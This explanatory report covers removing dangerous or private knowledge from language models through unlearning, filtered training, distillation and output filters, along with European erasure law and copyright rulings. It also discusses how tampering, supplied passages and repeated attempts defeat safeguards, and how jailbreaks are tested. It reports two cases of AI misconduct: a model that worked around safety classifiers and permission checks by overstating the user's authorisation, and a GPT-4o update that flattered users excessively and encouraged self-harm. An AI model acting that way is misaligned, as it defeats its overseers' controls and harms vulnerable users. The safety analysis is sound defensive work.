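They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general ability. With further training, it took 350 steps to regain its biology, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained with a strict document filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, took 350 steps as well. The advantage over filtering was that the model kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects for the same loss of biology.

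One training run also yields two models, one with the reserved weights for trusted users and one without them for everyone else. Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models were too small for WMDP scores to be informative, so they measured how well the models predicted text on the topic.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer who has already trained a model on everything can still get some of the benefit of leaving material out through **distillation**, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that the copy can lack knowledge that the original retained but did not reveal.

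Researchers began with one model trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to give the same predictions as the English one, on both Korean and English text, until their predictions nearly matched. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to do the same. Then they taught Korean to all three. The bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which were about equally slow. The three had behaved alike before they were taught Korean, so the difference must have been in their weights. This is strong evidence against judging removal by a model's outputs, however closely they match those of a model trained without the material.

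In practice no English-only model exists to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh one. They did the same with arithmetic, removing multiplication and division but keeping addition and subtraction. The copies relearned the removed material much more slowly than the unlearned originals did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the copy depends on the quality of the original. Copying worked less well in arithmetic after RMU, which had left the model with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep.

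The attraction is that nobody has to label the whole training set. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of it. The drawback is the cost of training a new model, which Lee and colleagues reduce by damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · β · *N*

*N* is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model is removed. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.8 with noise of 0.5 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. Distillation then repairs the general ability this harms. In tests on a language model with 100 million parameters, the method at its strongest setting matched the resistance of filtered training with 60–80% of the computation. Lee and colleagues also report better resistance on WMDP.

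### Comparing the resistance of small models

The methods have so far faced different topics, attacks and sizes of model.

| Method | Largest model, in parameters | Topic removed | Further training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |
| Token-level filtering | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as much as after RMU |
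| Confining the topic to reserved weights | 254 million | Biology | 7 times as much as after RMU |
| Distillation after unlearning | 100 million (language test) | Korean | In some cases, nearly as much as after filtering |

How much further training a filtered model withstands also depends on what counts as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to about a billion parameters without the most medical fifth of the training data. They then counted how many tokens of PubMed papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. With filtering alone, the largest model needed only 100,000 tokens, about a 3,000th of what the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood.

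The two figures probably measure different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning how such papers are written, but it needs the specific fact to answer a question about a virus. The models also differed in size and subject. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the figure of 305 million tokens applies to filtered models in general.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses the documents that the filter removed. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they take one step of gradient ascent on those documents. Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but it did limited harm to general ability when mixed into the original training. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. On medical exam questions, however, the method's lead over token-level filtering had disappeared by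 the end of the attack.

### Tigers and zebras

All these methods control what a model learns in training, but a user can still give it information afterwards. Shumailov and colleagues use a small example to explain why this can defeat even perfect removal of the material.

Suppose a model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. The developer completely removes the concept of a tiger so that the model can't reason about tigers. All six features remain, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user only has to write that a big, striped cat is called a tiger, and the model can reason about tigers again. If the developer also removed stripes, the model would no longer understand zebras.

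Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". If *M* is the original model, *M′* the model after removal and *x* a question on the forbidden subject, they expect that for a suitable prompt

*M′*(prompt + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

The argument holds only if the model can reason from a description and the user can supply one. It covers only dangerous or otherwise forbidden abilities. If Susan's number is no longer in the model, a user who pastes it in learns nothing about Susan from the model.

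They also consider teaching the model that certain subjects are off limits, but note that this may reveal useful information. If the model refuses to explain one particular recipe, a malicious user learns which recipe is worth pursuing.

### One thousand questions, with and without the source

Shumailov and colleagues reported no experiment, but *Deep Ignorance* did. A language model wrote a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without help and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models being tested answered every question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

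Given the abstract, the filtered models did well. The missing knowledge had not left them unable to read.

Models trained with circuit breaking did not answer correctly even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, because the training scrambles activations on the subject whether the information comes from the weights or from the prompt. Circuit breaking therefore complements filtering, and the team found that the two together also withstood some other attacks better than either alone. But the same scrambling would presumably keep the model from summarizing a legitimate paper on the subject for a student.

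No model withstood the combined attack of further training followed by a question given with the relevant passage. The training undoes the circuit breaking, and the passage supplies the information that the filter left out. Someone who has downloaded the weights can carry out both steps.

The team sees the filtered model's ability to use a passage it is given as an advantage for hosted models. A provider could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts. The public would get the same model without the database.

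### When a supplied passage is enough

In response to their own result, the team argue that a person who can find the passage and paste it into the prompt already has the information, so the model adds little. They say the same of a model with a search tool, because the person could have searched directly.

The reply is convincing for a single fact, which is all the experiment tested. The question was designed so that a layperson with the abstract could answer it easily. The models showed that they could use the text, but in each case it left them little to work out.

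On longer tasks, a model can help even someone who already has all the information. A cheese-making manual gives the temperature at which the curd should set, but it is less help to a beginner whose third batch has turned bitter although she followed the instructions. A model that has read the manual and her notes could compare the batches, suggest likely causes and propose what to change next. It could also help when the relevant facts are spread over 50 papers in technical language and the user doesn't know which of them matter. This kind of help depends mainly on how well the model reasons about the material, and very little on whether the user already has it.

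It is unknown whether a filtered model could give that help with dangerous biology. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained as conversational assistants and answered only one question at a time. They kept their general ability, which favours the attacker, but a model without the background may misread what it is given. When a question contained medical terms, Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated them but almost always used them wrongly. Those models were small, and Rathi and Radford expect that more capable ones might learn enough from a few examples in the prompt.

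They add that a model that has to work a subject out from supplied documents will write a lot about it in its intermediate reasoning, so a classifier that reads this reasoning has much more evidence than one that reads only a short question and answer. This helps only the developer of a hosted model.

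## Answering a deletion request or a copyright claim

Suppose Susan asks the company behind the assistant to erase her phone number, and the same week a music publisher demands that the assistant stop reciting one of its songs. Both requests concern specific material, so meeting them is simpler than making a model lose a topic such as bioweapons. The company can respond to each with a filter, with unlearning, or by training a new model without the material. Which response is enough depends partly on whether the law regards the weights as containing the number or the song, and judges and regulators disagree about that.

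### What Susan can ask for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Susan a right to erasure if, for example, the company no longer needs her data, she withdraws the consent it relied on, or it used the data unlawfully. There are exceptions, such as data the company must keep by law. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more if the request is complicated. Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy law allows 45 days, or 90 with an extension.

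Retraining from scratch hardly fits these deadlines. OpenAI has said it needs six months to train a new model, according to LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a German copyright judgment against the company. Bogen and colleagues consider handling many deletion requests in one run, which would save money but make some people wait longer.

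Susan's request also covers the copies of her page outside the model, which are in the company's training collection and perhaps in backups and chat logs. The company can delete these as it would any other record once it finds them, but finding them is hard because training collections aren't sorted by person. For photographs, Bogen and colleagues ask whether the company should remove only pictures of the person alone, or also family photos and pictures in which she is in the background.

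### Whether the weights hold personal data

In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that a large language model does not store personal data. In its view the weights hold only relations between fragments of words, so people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself. On this reading, Susan could demand that the assistant stop giving out her number, but not that the model be changed.

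The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a less generous view in an opinion of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to show that people are very unlikely to be able to extract data about individuals in the training set from the model, or to obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities should consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use. If a model passes this test, the GDPR does not apply to it, and Article 17 gives Susan no claim on its weights.

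Under the Board's test, the choice of attack matters legally as well as technically. The obvious way to extract data from a hosted model is to prompt it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further. A developer could therefore have a good case that a model is anonymous while its weights are private, and lose that case by publishing them.

How often the data appeared in training also matters. LG München I, the regional court that gave the copyright judgment, cited research suggesting that models memorise a text mainly because it occurs many times in the training data. A popular song appears on many websites. If Susan's number appeared only once, in a newsletter, the model may never have memorised it, and her claim on the weights would be weaker than the music publisher's.

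### What a filter gives her

Within days, a filter can stop the assistant from printing Susan's number. Bogen and colleagues compare this with a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the "right to be forgotten" in search engines. Google had to keep certain links out of the results on its EU versions, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Its measures had to prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from reaching the links. By that standard, a filter that occasionally fails might still be enough.

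The comparison is imperfect because Google linked to pages that other people had published, while the AI company copied Susan's page and trained on it. Hiding the number also doesn't address any complaint about consent.

The privacy group noyb has made a similar argument in complaints against OpenAI. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it on prompts such as his name without blocking everything else about him. The second, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely told him that he was in prison for murdering two of his children, mixing this with true details such as his home town. noyb argued that hiding the story from users did not erase it, since the false data could remain in the model.

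Removal is also a poor fit for Holmen's case. Probably no training page called him a murderer, so there would be nothing to put in a forget set, and a model retrained without the pages that mention him could still generate a false claim that someone with his name committed a crime. An output filter or a change to the model's behaviour fits this harm better than deletion. Susan's number is different because there is a specific page to delete.

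The filter's record of Susan's number is less risky if the company stores a fingerprint, a code calculated from the number, instead of the number itself. But a plain fingerprint gives little protection, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and someone who stole the list could calculate the fingerprint of each and look for a match. The company should therefore calculate the fingerprints with a secret key and store the key separately from the list. Under the GDPR, a fingerprint that the company can still link to Susan would probably remain personal data.

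### What unlearning and retraining give her

Unlearning may take the number out of the weights, but usually nobody can guarantee that it has. An exception is what Bogen and colleagues call structural removal. A developer might, for example, divide the training data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. To delete Susan's page, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it. The deletion is as complete as with full retraining and takes about a tenth of the computation. Bogen and colleagues point out that the developer has to plan for this before training, so it can't be applied afterwards to a model such as Llama 3, and that even this method is very expensive for large generative models.

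For an ordinary trained model, the company has to rely on approximate unlearning and then show that it worked. Checking only that the assistant no longer gives the number provides poor evidence, because a model that refused every question would also pass. Yoon and colleagues also cite research in which quantization, a routine step that rounds a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, brought back material the model was supposed to have forgotten.

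A better check is a **membership inference attack**, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in its training data. The attack might look for texts that the model predicts unusually well. The benchmark MUSE, which Yoon and colleagues describe, runs such attacks on the unlearned model and on a retrained one and compares their AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random outside one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the attack scores 0.5 on the retrained model. A score of 0.8 on the unlearned model would mean that traces of the page remain. A score of 0.2 would also be a failure, because the model would predict the page unusually badly, and an observer could infer that somebody had removed it.

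A company that chose unlearning has no retrained model to compare with, but it can still try to extract the number and document its attempts. Bogen and colleagues expect that the legal test for suppression would be whether the effort was reasonable, and that the evidence would be how hard the information is to extract.

Retraining without the page does end the page's influence on the model. As with the old club newsletter, the new model may still produce the number. Bogen and colleagues argue that this may not matter for a complaint about consent, provided the remaining data were lawfully obtained. Neither retraining nor unlearning removes a record that the assistant created. If it guessed Susan's health and stored the guess in a customer profile, the company has to delete that entry separately. California's regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a business uses them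 to build a profile.

If a company collected data unlawfully, regulators can also go further than Susan asked and seek deletion of the whole model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

### A mouse, a superhero and a threshold

The music publisher relies instead on copyright, which protects the particular expression in a work, such as the words of a lyric, but not the facts or ideas in it. In the United States, courts ask whether the alleged copy is "substantially similar" to the protected expression. A substantially similar copy may still be lawful, for instance as a parody.

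Retraining without the rights holder's files does not guarantee that similar outputs stop. Bogen and colleagues show this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, under which creators allow others to reuse their work. The training set contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model still drew a figure that a court could find substantially similar to him when prompted with "Mickey Mouse". It had learned what he looks like from people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World. A developer who wanted to prevent this through the training data would have to find and remove holiday photos as well as cartoons, and might have to remove pictures of other cartoon mice.

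A filter has the opposite problem, because it must be able to recognize Spider-Man to block him. It would probably also block parodies and other superheroes in similar colours.

One might hope to solve this by setting the filter's threshold carefully. Such a filter calculates how similar an output *x* is to a protected work *w* and blocks it if

*s*(*x*, *w*) > *t*

Suppose a filter blocks an output when the longest run of words it shares with a protected text exceeds *t* words. LG München I found that four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's song "Männer", 15 words in all, were protected on their own because of their repeated openings and the tension between outward strength and hidden weakness. To block those lines, *t* has to be below 15. But a newspaper article that is protected as a whole may contain a 30-word list of football results, which anyone may repeat because they are facts. To allow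 that list, *t* has to be at least 30, so no value of *t* handles both cases correctly.

A more sophisticated measure would not solve this, because the law does not apply one measure to all works. Bogen and colleagues observe that copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work and harmless with another. The Munich judges, applying EU law, asked whether creative elements of the original were recognisable, and gave less weight to the overall impression. Wrong or invented lines elsewhere in the chatbot's answer did not help OpenAI. Purpose and date also matter. For example, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse entered the public domain in the United States in January 2024, while later versions remained protected. A threshold can flag likely copies for blocking or review, but a developer should expect it to pass some infringing outputs and block some lawful ones.

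### Munich: the lyrics are in the model

So far the publisher's complaint has been about outputs. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, also argued that OpenAI's models themselves contained copies of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) agreed on 11 November 2025.

Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were, and got recognisable lyrics back. They used GPT-4 and, with web search switched off, custom assistants built on GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that users can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a prompt of 13 riddles whose answers spelled out lines from two of the songs. The judges found that this demonstration supported GEMA, since GEMA's own questions supplied none of the words. The lyrics were too long and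 complex to match by chance.

Under German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with technical help. The judges held that the model's weights met this definition even though nobody could point to where a song's lyrics were stored. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which is still a copy although it loses part of the original sound, and to a type of JPEG file that spreads the picture's information throughout the file. They also held that a copy exists even if retrieving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. By that reasoning, an output filter can't cure the infringement, because it makes the lyrics harder to retrieve but doesn't remove them from the weights.

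OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted the exception for assembling training data but not for training itself. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not permit them to train on protected works at all.

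They therefore made two orders, one against copies in the model and one against the outputs, each with a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. OpenAI asked for at least six months to adapt. The court refused, because the company had known of the complaint for more than a year and could have trained a new model in that time. It also pointed out that OpenAI could buy a licence.

The table applies the court's reasoning to the possible responses. The court did not itself rule on unlearning.

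| Response | Order against copies in the model | Order against outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Not enough, since the lyrics stay in the weights | Enough if it catches every recognisable passage |
| Unlearning | Enough only if the lyrics can't be recovered, even with full access to the weights | Enough if the lyrics no longer appear |
| Retraining without the lyrics | Enough if no other copies, such as fan pages, remain in the data | Likely to be enough, except where a search tool supplies the text |
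| A licence | Enough | Enough, if it covers outputs |

Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need to combine several measures, including filters, licences, retraining for future versions and guidelines that restrict outputs. The advice is sensible, but filters and guidelines can satisfy only the order against outputs.

The same court extended this approach to music in *GEMA v Suno*. In its judgment of 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs, to stop storing certain works in Germany "in the form of parameters" or other data structures. The court made separate orders against the outputs and against copying the works in the United States for training. GEMA had argued that Suno's safeguards dealt only with reproduction in the output, not with memorisation. GEMA's evidence depended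 more on prompting than it had in the OpenAI case, as its staff entered each song's full lyrics, title and style. For one song they entered the same prompt 176 times, and for another song, four times. GEMA then chose the most striking results.

### London: no copy, but a different case

On 4 November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued Stability, the maker of Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them, so a filter was enough to end that part of the dispute.

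The remaining question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge held that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she found that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one, because they did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. On this view, a developer who stops a model from showing users infringing pictures has no copy left to remove from the model itself. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

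The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the claims were different. Getty argued that a model is an infringing copy if making it involved copying, but did not claim that the weights contained its pictures. GEMA claimed that the weights contained the lyrics, and proved it to the court's satisfaction by extracting them from the model. An English judge shown evidence of a memorised photograph might decide differently from the judge in Getty's case, and a German court without such evidence might reject a claim like GEMA's. So for a developer, testing for memorisation matters in both countries.

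Neither ruling settles the matter. In May 2026 the official text of the Munich judgment listed OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court but no decision on it, though GEMA could enforce the orders in the meantime by depositing security. The EU's Court of Justice may also settle some of these questions for all member states, and Meese points to a case already before it, C-250/25. Critics dispute the Munich court's reasoning. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* describes it as law and technology "talking past each other". Bogen and colleagues report that US courts have so far rejected the claim that models themselves are derivative works, meaning adaptations that need the copyright holder's permission.

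### A retrained model as evidence

A developer might also use retraining as proof in a copyright dispute. Someone who creates a similar work independently does not infringe, so the developer could train a second model without the publisher's song and show that it writes much the same lyrics. This would seem to prove that the song in the training data did not cause the output.

Bogen and colleagues call the argument tempting but incorrect. The second model may have learned the song from cover versions, quotations or other copies, as CommonCanvas learned about Mickey Mouse from photographs. The opposite result also proves less than it seems to, because chance in training could explain a difference between the two models. The defence was not available in the OpenAI case, because the judges had already found that the model contained the lyrics.

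### What the EU's code of practice asks

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter asks companies that sign to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical measures to keep their models from unlawfully reproducing protected training material. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against such uses in the documentation. They must give rights holders a contact for complaints.

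A filter, unlearning or training that reduces memorisation could each count as such a measure. The code sets no threshold for similarity and doesn't require a developer to remove a work from a model that has already learned it. It also states that following the code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a signatory with a good output filter could still lose a case like GEMA's. Other measures in the chapter concern the training data, such as respecting a website's machine-readable refusal to let AI companies collect its pages, and these could prevent a copy from entering the weights.

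### Illegal images in the training data

Blocking the output is not enough for sexual images of children, because possessing the images is itself a crime in most countries. Bogen and colleagues say removal may be necessary here, though not sufficient.

In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned pictures, included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the list to train versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the organisation behind it, took the list offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

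A developer who finds such images has to remove them from the training collection and every backup, and follow the law on reporting them. The difficulty with the Spider-Man filter is partly solvable here, because child protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of known images, which let a developer find matches without holding the pictures. The fingerprints work only for images that somebody has already identified, so they do not recognise new ones that a model generates.

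Deleting the files does not change a model that has already trained on them. Unlearning might weaken what it learned, but further training easily undoes most unlearning, so a developer could not responsibly publish the weights after unlearning alone. Retraining on the cleaned data removes the images' influence, but the retrained model may still be able to produce new illegal images because, as Stability's chief executive recognised, a model that has learned to draw both children and pornography can combine the two. The developer therefore has to remove the illegal images and filter the outputs. It also has to exclude lawful pornography, lawful pictures of children, or both from the training data.

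## Using both, and repairing them after release

Developers also often combine protections for problems less extreme than illegal images. Filters, unlearning and training without the material fail in different circumstances, and some are much quicker to repair than others after a model's release.

### Five failures and what still helps

The table takes a dangerous topic, such as biology related to weapons, and shows whether each protection still helps when something goes wrong.

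| What goes wrong | Filter | Unlearning after training | Training without the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user disguises the request | Partly; it catches the disguises it recognises | Yes, as far as the knowledge is really gone | Yes; the model has little to reveal, however the user asks |
| A user supplies the missing information in the prompt | Yes, if it recognises the supplied text or the reply | Rarely | No |
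| Someone tampers with the weights | No | Briefly; a few training steps usually undo it | Yes, until the attacker trains the model on the missing material |
| Someone steals the model | No | Only against a thief who uses the model as it is | Yes, with the same limit as for tampering |
| People find a harmful use that nobody foresaw | Not at first, but the developer can add it | Not until the developer unlearns the new material too | Not until the developer trains another model |

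When a user supplies the information, circuit breaking can help as well as a filter, until somebody trains the model further.

Unlearning doesn't help much against theft if the developer has kept the original model, because a thief would rather steal the original. Developers therefore also have to protect the model files. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra's weights. It did this because Astra, given suitable tools, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

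OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is an example of an unforeseen harm. Casper and colleagues recount that outside testers found the updated model excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. Flattery isn't a topic that a developer could have put in a forget set, and OpenAI fixed the fault by restoring the previous version.

Some abilities may also be hard to remove because they don't come from identifiable material. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic writes that any cybersecurity skill the model has probably emerges from its general capabilities rather than from targeted training. If so, a developer could leave every hacking manual out of the training data and still get a model that can find security flaws.

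### Ten thousand malicious requests

Suppose a service receives 10,000 malicious requests and its filter misses 1% of them. The other 9,900 get no answer, and 100 reach the model. If the model was trained without the dangerous material and can answer only a tenth of those, 10 people get what they wanted. The general formula is

answers = requests × P(filter misses) × P(model answers, given that the filter missed)

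The condition in the last term matters because multiplying 1% by 10% is correct only if the failures are independent. That means the model must be as likely to be able to answer the requests that pass the filter as the ones that don't.

They may not be. Somebody skilled enough to get past a good filter is more likely than most people to know where to find a relevant paper and paste it in. Call the share of those 100 people who do this *s*, and suppose that the model can always answer once it has the paper. The number of answers is then

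100 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1)

This gives 10 if nobody supplies the material, 55 if half do, 91 if nine-tenths do, and 100 if everyone does. In the last case, leaving the material out of training adds no protection beyond the filter's. The assumption behind these figures is pessimistic, because the tests in which models answered from a supplied passage covered only single facts.

The dependence can also help the developer. A request with a paper on a dangerous virus attached is easier to recognise than a short question, so the filter may miss fewer such requests.

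Repeated attempts make it more likely that a person gets past a filter, but they don't teach the model an answer it lacks. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting past it at least once. Missing knowledge can therefore be worth more against determined users than the first calculation suggests, provided they can't supply it themselves.

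Both protections may also fail together if the developer overlooks a dangerous subject. This can happen when the same list of subjects determines both the filter's rules and the material left out of training. Having different experts write a separate list for each protection would reduce this risk.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they combine

When Anthropic deployed its weapons classifiers in 2025, it said it was offering rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and had prepared a range of rapid responses to any that turned up. It had also hired outside firms to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details.

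The list was much the same in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the protections against chemical and biological misuse as real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic also trained the models further to behave as it wants. For cybersecurity, it uses a combination of a probe and a separate classifier, modelled on its earlier weapons filters.

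OpenAI lists similar layers: refusal training, classifiers around the model, offline detection, and action against people who misuse the service. It says it has strengthened the safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations.

Both companies filter their training data, but their descriptions are vague. Anthropic mentions "classification" and removing duplicates, but doesn't name any subject it left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes Astra's text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". An outsider can't tell from either phrase whether the model lacks any particular dangerous knowledge.

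Neither company's list of layers includes unlearning. A likely reason is that both keep these models on their own servers, where filters work, and want to sell the full abilities to some customers.

Monitoring can catch failures that a filter may miss, including cases where the model works around the filter. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic reports that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs and that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

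The companies assess for themselves how well these measures work. Anthropic considers the remaining risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe low but not negligible, and doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic let outsiders test a near-final version of the model for other dangers, such as acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

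### One model, different safeguards

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra filters on dangerous uses of biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos, with looser filters, to people and organisations it has vetted. Giving different users the same model with different safeguards is called **tiered access**.

Filters make it easy to give different users different access, because the service can look up who is asking and apply the matching rules to each request. If a virologist and a stranger ask the same model the same question, the service can give a full answer only to the virologist. If the developer had removed virology from the weights, the model could not answer either of them.

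A developer who prefers removal can still serve both groups, but must give trusted users another way to get the removed material. Li and colleagues suggested running two models, the original and the unlearned one. Shilov and colleagues' reserved weights produce both versions from one training run. A developer can also give trusted users a database of the missing papers, which has the advantage that no version of the model contains the material.

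When tiered access relies on filters, the model's weights still contain all the restricted knowledge, so anyone who steals the weights gets it. Stolen passwords also become more dangerous, because an attacker who logs in as a vetted laboratory faces looser filters. To counter this, Anthropic searches for leaked login details, and its vetting in 2025 included checking each organisation's information security. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers institutions' biosafety and security controls, among other things, before giving selected ones a less restricted service.

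Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the first version, passed certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing them. Fable 5.1 still does this with cybersecurity requests on most interfaces. Its classifiers were triggered throughout every cybersecurity test that Anthropic ran, so Anthropic concludes that the public version performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

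The result resembles what unlearning is meant to produce, a model that is worse at one subject and unchanged elsewhere, without damage to the weights. False alarms also do less harm, since a student whose harmless question triggers the filter gets a weaker answer instead of none. However, this works only when the filter recognises the subject, and an attacker who gets past the filter reaches the strong model.

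### Repair in service

The quickest repair is a change to the system prompt. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June 2026, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic says updates to Claude.ai's system prompt largely dealt with the problem. These updates reach only people who use Claude.ai, because a business that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt.

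Retraining a filter takes longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that it could release the model before it had a more precise filter. Users who asked about their lab results, for example, might get an answer from a weaker model instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes the repair. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that define forbidden and allowed content, consulted experts on them, generated new training examples and retrained the filter, without having to change Fable 5 itself. It then checked that the new version still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model, though virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

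False alarms can fall because the classifier has improved or because the rules allow more, and the figures don't always separate the two. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because the new rules let users search for software flaws, which the old rules forbade. The classifier may also have improved.

When people find jailbreaks after release, developers need to decide which to fix first. Anthropic rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic also searches for weaknesses itself. In one automated test, an attacking model can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when the filter has blocked it, and can go back to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else.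 This comes closer to a persistent human attacker than a fixed list of prompts does.

Repairing unlearning in a hosted model takes more work, because the developer has to run the unlearning again with a larger forget set and then repeat every check, including the relearning tests. A new version trained from the original weights also needs its own unlearning, whereas a separate classifier can often stay in place. A probe can't, because it reads the activations of one particular model. A model trained without the material is the slowest to repair, since repairing it can mean training a new one for months.

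Once the weights are public, the developer can publish a better version but cannot withdraw the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o, which OpenAI could roll back to an earlier version, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the developer published a filter with the weights, as Stability did with its safety checker, it also cannot repair the copies already in use.

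The developer therefore has to look for faults before release. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing in stages, so that a developer can first offer partial access, watch for unexpected uses, and change the safeguards or the plan. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on evidence that a model is safe. A staged release gives a developer some time to repair faults, though a harmful use may still appear only after millions of people have the model.

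### Requests that keep arriving

A company that removes Susan's number will soon get many more requests. Pan and Wang think updating a model for each one is impractical, so they expect companies to collect requests and process them in rounds. They want the result to be the same whatever order the requests arrive in, and they don't want any round to bring back what an earlier one removed.

The GDPR's usual deadline of one month would mean about 12 rounds a year. If each round removed 3% of the model's remaining general ability, about 69% (0.97¹²) would be left after a year and 54% after 20 rounds. Ren and colleagues write that the loss per round is often much greater than 3%, especially for methods that change the weights, and that companies are likely to receive far more than 20 requests.

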